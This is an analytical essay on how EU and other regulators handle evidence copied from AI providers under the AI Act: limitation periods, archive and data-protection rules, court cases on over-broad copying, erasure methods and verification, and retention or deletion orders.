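The Commission has five years to fine a model provider, starting when a continuing breach ends. Every step it takes to investigate the breach restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten. These steps include requesting documents, requesting access to a model, inviting the provider to a structured dialogue and opening proceedings. The limit excludes any time a court spends reviewing the decision.

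Suppose a provider stops breaking the rules on 1 March 2027:

| Date | Event | Last date for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The breach ends | March 2032 |
| June 2030 | The Commission requests documents | June 2035 |
| February 2034 | The Commission opens proceedings | March 2037, the ten-year maximum |
| January 2036 | The Commission fines the provider | – |
| March 2036 | The provider goes to court, which stops the clock | – |
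| March 2039 | The court annuls the fine because of a procedural error | March 2040 |

In March 2039 the Commission would have a year to correct its error and issue a new fine, using evidence it might have collected nine years earlier. This example assumes three years in court, but appeals can take longer. The Commission fined the cable maker Prysmian in 2014, and the company's last appeal ended in 2020, more than 11 years after inspectors had copied its hard drives.

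CCIA Europe had asked the Commission to make each investigative step pause the five-year period instead of restarting it, and to provide a complete list of the steps that count, but the Commission did neither.

If the court upholds the fine, Article 11 gives the Commission another five years to collect it, starting when the decision becomes final. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts this period, with no overall limit. But the Commission needs only the decision and the payment records to collect a fine, so Article 11 does not justify keeping training data.

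The AI Office also has five years in cases about AI systems. The Digital Omnibus leaves the definition of when that period restarts to a later implementing act, so the maximum length can't be calculated from the Omnibus alone.

These dates show how long the Commission might need its evidence, but it doesn't need everything it copied. In Prysmian's case, it wiped the copied drives in 2009 and kept the documents it had selected, which were enough for a case that lasted another decade.

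### Archives

The European Commission uses a common retention list to decide whether to destroy or preserve a file after closing it, according to its *Document management policy*. It has up to 15 years to choose which files to keep as historical archives, and it opens those archives to the public after 30 years. Commercial secrets can stay closed for longer, although a 2026 model's weights would probably have little commercial value by then.

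The retention list does not set the retention period for personal data inside a file. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Fourth revision of the common retention list* (2026) confirms this. The Commission told the supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, that it documents those periods separately for each kind of processing. A single folder from an AI investigation could therefore be subject to three rules: the list for the file, a separate period for the personal data in it, and Article 78(2) for everything collected from the company. It is unclear what period the Commission has chosen for AI Act files.

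Some archive rules conflict with early deletion. EUR-Lex's *Managing European Commission records and archives* explains that records must stay readable throughout their storage period, so an official who registers a copied dataset as a record can't simply destroy its decryption key. A recital in *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/2121* (2021) says that erasing personal data from archived records would undermine their integrity and authenticity.

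Article 78(2) requires deletion "in accordance with applicable Union or national law", and the Commission could cite this phrase to argue that its archive rules take priority. A company could answer that the Act ranks above internal rules on records, so those rules can't cancel a duty in it. The company probably has the better argument about weights and datasets, while the Commission has a good case for keeping its decisions and letters. Officials can avoid most of the conflict by never registering bulk data as a record. They can file a short description and a hash instead, and keep the data in separate storage that they can wipe. The European Commission's (2020) implementing rules also contain a procedure for eliminating records, separate from the one for sending files to the archives. National authorities have their own archive laws, so one country could delete a dataset that another keeps.

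### A copied server in Norway

In *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether officials may copy far more than they need if they promise to delete it. Norwegian tax officials auditing a holding company in Bergen had demanded a copy of a server it shared with other companies. In March 2004 the two sides compromised on a backup tape, which the tax office would keep sealed while the companies complained. The tape held 112,316 files, including employees' private email, and only a small part concerned the audit.

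Norway's Supreme Court allowed the copying in 2007. It understood that the tax office would destroy the copy after reviewing it and delete all traces from its computers. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by five votes to two that Norway had not violated the companies' right to respect for their home and correspondence. The judges counted the planned deletion as a safeguard, along with the seal, the companies' right to attend the review, and the officials' duty to return irrelevant documents. The judges did not ask for proof of deletion because they saw no reason to doubt that the officials would follow the procedure.

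The tape's history gives some reason for doubt. Officials had sealed this copy for one audit, but the police obtained a court order to seize it for a separate tax fraud investigation, and tax staff searched it for them in early 2006. The police then had the electronic documents deleted and the printouts shredded. In June 2007 the tax office copied the tape to hard disk to make the files readable. According to the Norwegian government, the office had the tape for almost six years.

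The two dissenting judges objected that Norwegian law had no rules on keeping, returning or destroying the copy, and that deleted electronic data can be reconstructed. The court later gave weight to a similar concern in *Saber v. Norway* (2020), after police copied a phone containing messages to lawyers. According to Lexploria, a legal research service, a police report described deleting data but gave no clear basis or form for the procedure. The court found a violation, mainly because Norway had no established framework for protecting messages between lawyers and clients.

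The human rights convention binds national authorities directly. It does not bind the AI Office, but EU courts interpret the matching right in the EU Charter in line with the convention. A written deletion procedure would therefore make it easier for both national authorities and the AI Office to defend copying more than they need.

### Rules in the United States, the UK and China

In the United States, section 4.12 of the FTC's rules, published in the eCFR (the online edition of American federal regulations), lets a company recover material that the FTC has not received into evidence. The company must describe the material in a written request. It can get the material back once the proceeding has closed, or if the FTC finishes its analysis and starts no proceeding within a reasonable time.

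The FTC doesn't return copies it made itself, except in extraordinary circumstances. Its staff decide which of the remaining documents to preserve under federal records law, and dispose of the rest. Under a National Archives schedule (2021), the FTC keeps certain merger-review files for ten years after they become inactive, then destroys them.

Much of this rule dates from 1981, when an agency that returned a box of paper might have no copy left. If a company sends training data on a hard drive and the FTC loads it onto a server, returning the drive leaves the copy on the server. The American rule sets out how and when the company can make a request, which the European rule, Article 78(2), does not. The European rule is stronger in that the authority must delete the data without waiting for a request.

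The UK Information Commissioner's Office may keep material it has seized under a warrant for as long as is necessary in all the circumstances. But the UK's version of the GDPR requires the office to delete personal data it no longer needs. That rule would cover the contents of a web crawl, but usually not filter code.

China has a similar divide. Its generative AI measures require officials to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, but do not set a deletion date. The Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to state bodies as well as companies, requires them to delete personal information once they have achieved the purpose of processing it. A developer could cite that law to seek deletion of the chat logs that police copied, but would need another legal basis for deleting the weights, unless they contained personal information.

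### What officials can delete early

Officials can delete many kinds of material early if they keep enough to show what they examined and how they reached their findings:

| Material | When to delete it | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | After testing, if the company has to keep the same version | Hash, version and test settings |
| Copied datasets | After the search | Relevant extracts, with each file's hash and position |
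| Random samples | When the case is final, or earlier if officials can draw them again | Hash of the dataset, random seed and counts |
| Query logs | The model's answers when the case is final | The regulator's own prompts |
| Test results | With the case file | Scores and methods, if the archive rules require it |
| Notes | Copied secrets when the case is final; the rest with the case file | Conclusions |
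| Tools trained on company data | With the data they learned from | The code, without the learned parameters |
| Backups | At the same time as the originals | Nothing |

The model's weights are the most urgent thing to delete, because a leak would do the most damage and officials rarely need a copy after the tests. If the company disputes a result, someone will have to rerun the test on exactly the same model, so the company can keep the model and the regulator can keep its hash to check that it hasn't changed. Officials who fine-tuned the model to test whether its safeguards would survive should also delete their altered version, since it may be more dangerous than the original.

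If an inspector reports that 30 documents in a random sample of 3,000 contained bank account numbers, deleting the other 2,970 would weaken the estimate, because the company may want to check them. An inspector who recorded the random seed and the dataset's hash could delete the whole sample and draw it again from the company's copy.

Query logs contain the regulator's prompts and the model's answers. The regulator will want to keep its prompts secret and reuse them on other models. The answers may include personal data or a working way to bypass the safeguards, and officials should keep those only as evidence. The company has no matching duty to erase its own records of the tests. The implementing regulation lets the Commission have logging disabled, but doesn't mention deleting existing logs.

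Article 78(2) does not mention tools that a regulator trains on company data. A lie detector trained on a model's activations contains information about that model, and a classifier trained on a dataset may have memorised parts of it. As with a developer's model, a tool trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If a search index contains the text it searches, a regulator that deletes the original dataset but keeps the index still has the text.

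Other organisations may also hold copies, including the national authorities with which the AI Office must share some of its information. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can request information from market surveillance authorities when they need it for their work. Deleting the Commission's own files does not remove the copies it has sent to others, so it needs to keep a list of recipients and instruct each one to delete its copies.

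### Erasing the data

Deleting a file in the usual way removes it from the folder but often leaves its contents on the drive. The American standards agency NIST describes three stronger methods in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), last revised in September 2025. Clearing a drive, usually by overwriting it, defeats ordinary recovery software. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in a laboratory. Destroying the drive, for example by shredding or melting it, does the same and also makes the drive unusable. The guidelines don't bind the Commission, but a company could reasonably ask for purging or destruction if officials have held its model weights.

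Overwriting large datasets is slow. A 24-terabyte copy of Olmo 3's pre-training text would take about 33 hours to overwrite at 200 megabytes a second. Overwriting is also unreliable on solid-state drives, which spread new data over different cells to reduce wear, so they can leave old data in place.

Cryptographic erasure avoids both problems. Officials encrypt the data before they first write it to the drive, and later destroy the key. Keys are commonly 256 bits long, so erasing just 32 bytes makes the 24 terabytes unreadable. This also works for backups, as long as they contain only encrypted data and no copy of the key. If each case has its own key, officials can erase one company's data without affecting another's.

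The method fails if anyone has saved a decrypted copy or a second copy of the key. Officials who know from the start that they will have to erase the data can prevent this by opening it only on one isolated machine. They can't rely on encrypting the data later, because encrypting a file already on a solid-state drive may leave the unencrypted version behind.

### How a company can check

A company can check that a particular drive is empty, but it can't prove that nobody has another copy. Article 78(2) does not require the authority to tell the company when it deletes data or to provide a certificate, though the company can ask for one. NIST's guidelines describe a certificate that identifies the drive, the erasure method, the check that followed and the person responsible. The company can compare the certificate with the list of items that officials took during an inspection to see whether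 any drives are unaccounted for.

A regulator could also let the company's lawyers watch the erasure. The Commission already lets them watch it open sealed copies in Brussels, so this would be a small addition.

Splitting the encryption key gives the company more control. The regulator and the company each hold a random number as long as the key, and only the two numbers together produce the key. Either side can make the encrypted copy permanently unreadable by destroying its number. During an investigation, a company could use this to destroy evidence against itself, so a neutral third party, such as a notary, could hold the company's number until the case is final. This still does not protect against copies that officials made while the data was decrypted.

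Perito and Tsudik (2010) proposed a more direct test in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. The verifier sends a device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device has to return a value that depends on all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device with no other storage has to overwrite everything it held. They designed the test for small devices. Sending enough random data to fill a 24-terabyte drive would take hours, and the company would have to confirm the drive's true capacity and rule out any link to other storage.

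If an authority refuses to say whether it has deleted anything, the company's options in the EU are fairly weak. It can complain to the European Ombudsman about the Commission, but the Ombudsman can't issue binding orders. The European Data Protection Supervisor has stronger powers, but only over personal data. A company would do better to agree on the deletion method and certificate before it hands over a copy, while the authority still wants its cooperation.

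### What the company must keep or delete

The company may have to keep the originals after the regulator deletes its copies. Under Article 75a(6)(b), the AI Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess whether an AI system complies with the Act. This is often the best way to allow early deletion when a court case runs long, because the evidence survives without the regulator storing it. The risk is that the company under suspicion could alter or lose the evidence. If the regulator keeps a hash of each file, it can detect changes, and a company that loses a file it was ordered to keep risks a fine.

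The Act has no express retention order for general-purpose models. If a provider won't commit to keeping the tested version, the Commission has a better reason to hold on to its own copy of the weights. Providers that worry about leaks should therefore offer such a commitment.

Article 75a(6)(b) doesn't say when a retention order ends, so it is unclear whether closing a case releases the company. The company should get written confirmation before it deletes anything. An order with no end date can also harm other people. In May 2025, the court in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. The AI Office could limit this harm by naming the files it needs and reviewing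 the order every few months.

Regulators sometimes order a company to delete its own model as a remedy for breaking the law. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The company also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which Article 78(2) does not require of a regulator.

The AI Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but doesn't mention deleting it. EU data protection authorities, however, may order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model if milder measures are not enough, according to the European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models. Such an order has little effect on a model whose weights are already public, because the developer can delete only its own copies.

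One authority could order a company to delete a model while another orders it to preserve the model as evidence. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that EU law requires a company to keep. The company could probably comply with both orders by taking the model out of use, restricting access to an encrypted copy, and deleting that copy when the AI Office lifts its preservation order. It should first ask both authorities to confirm this in writing, since nobody can restore a deleted model.
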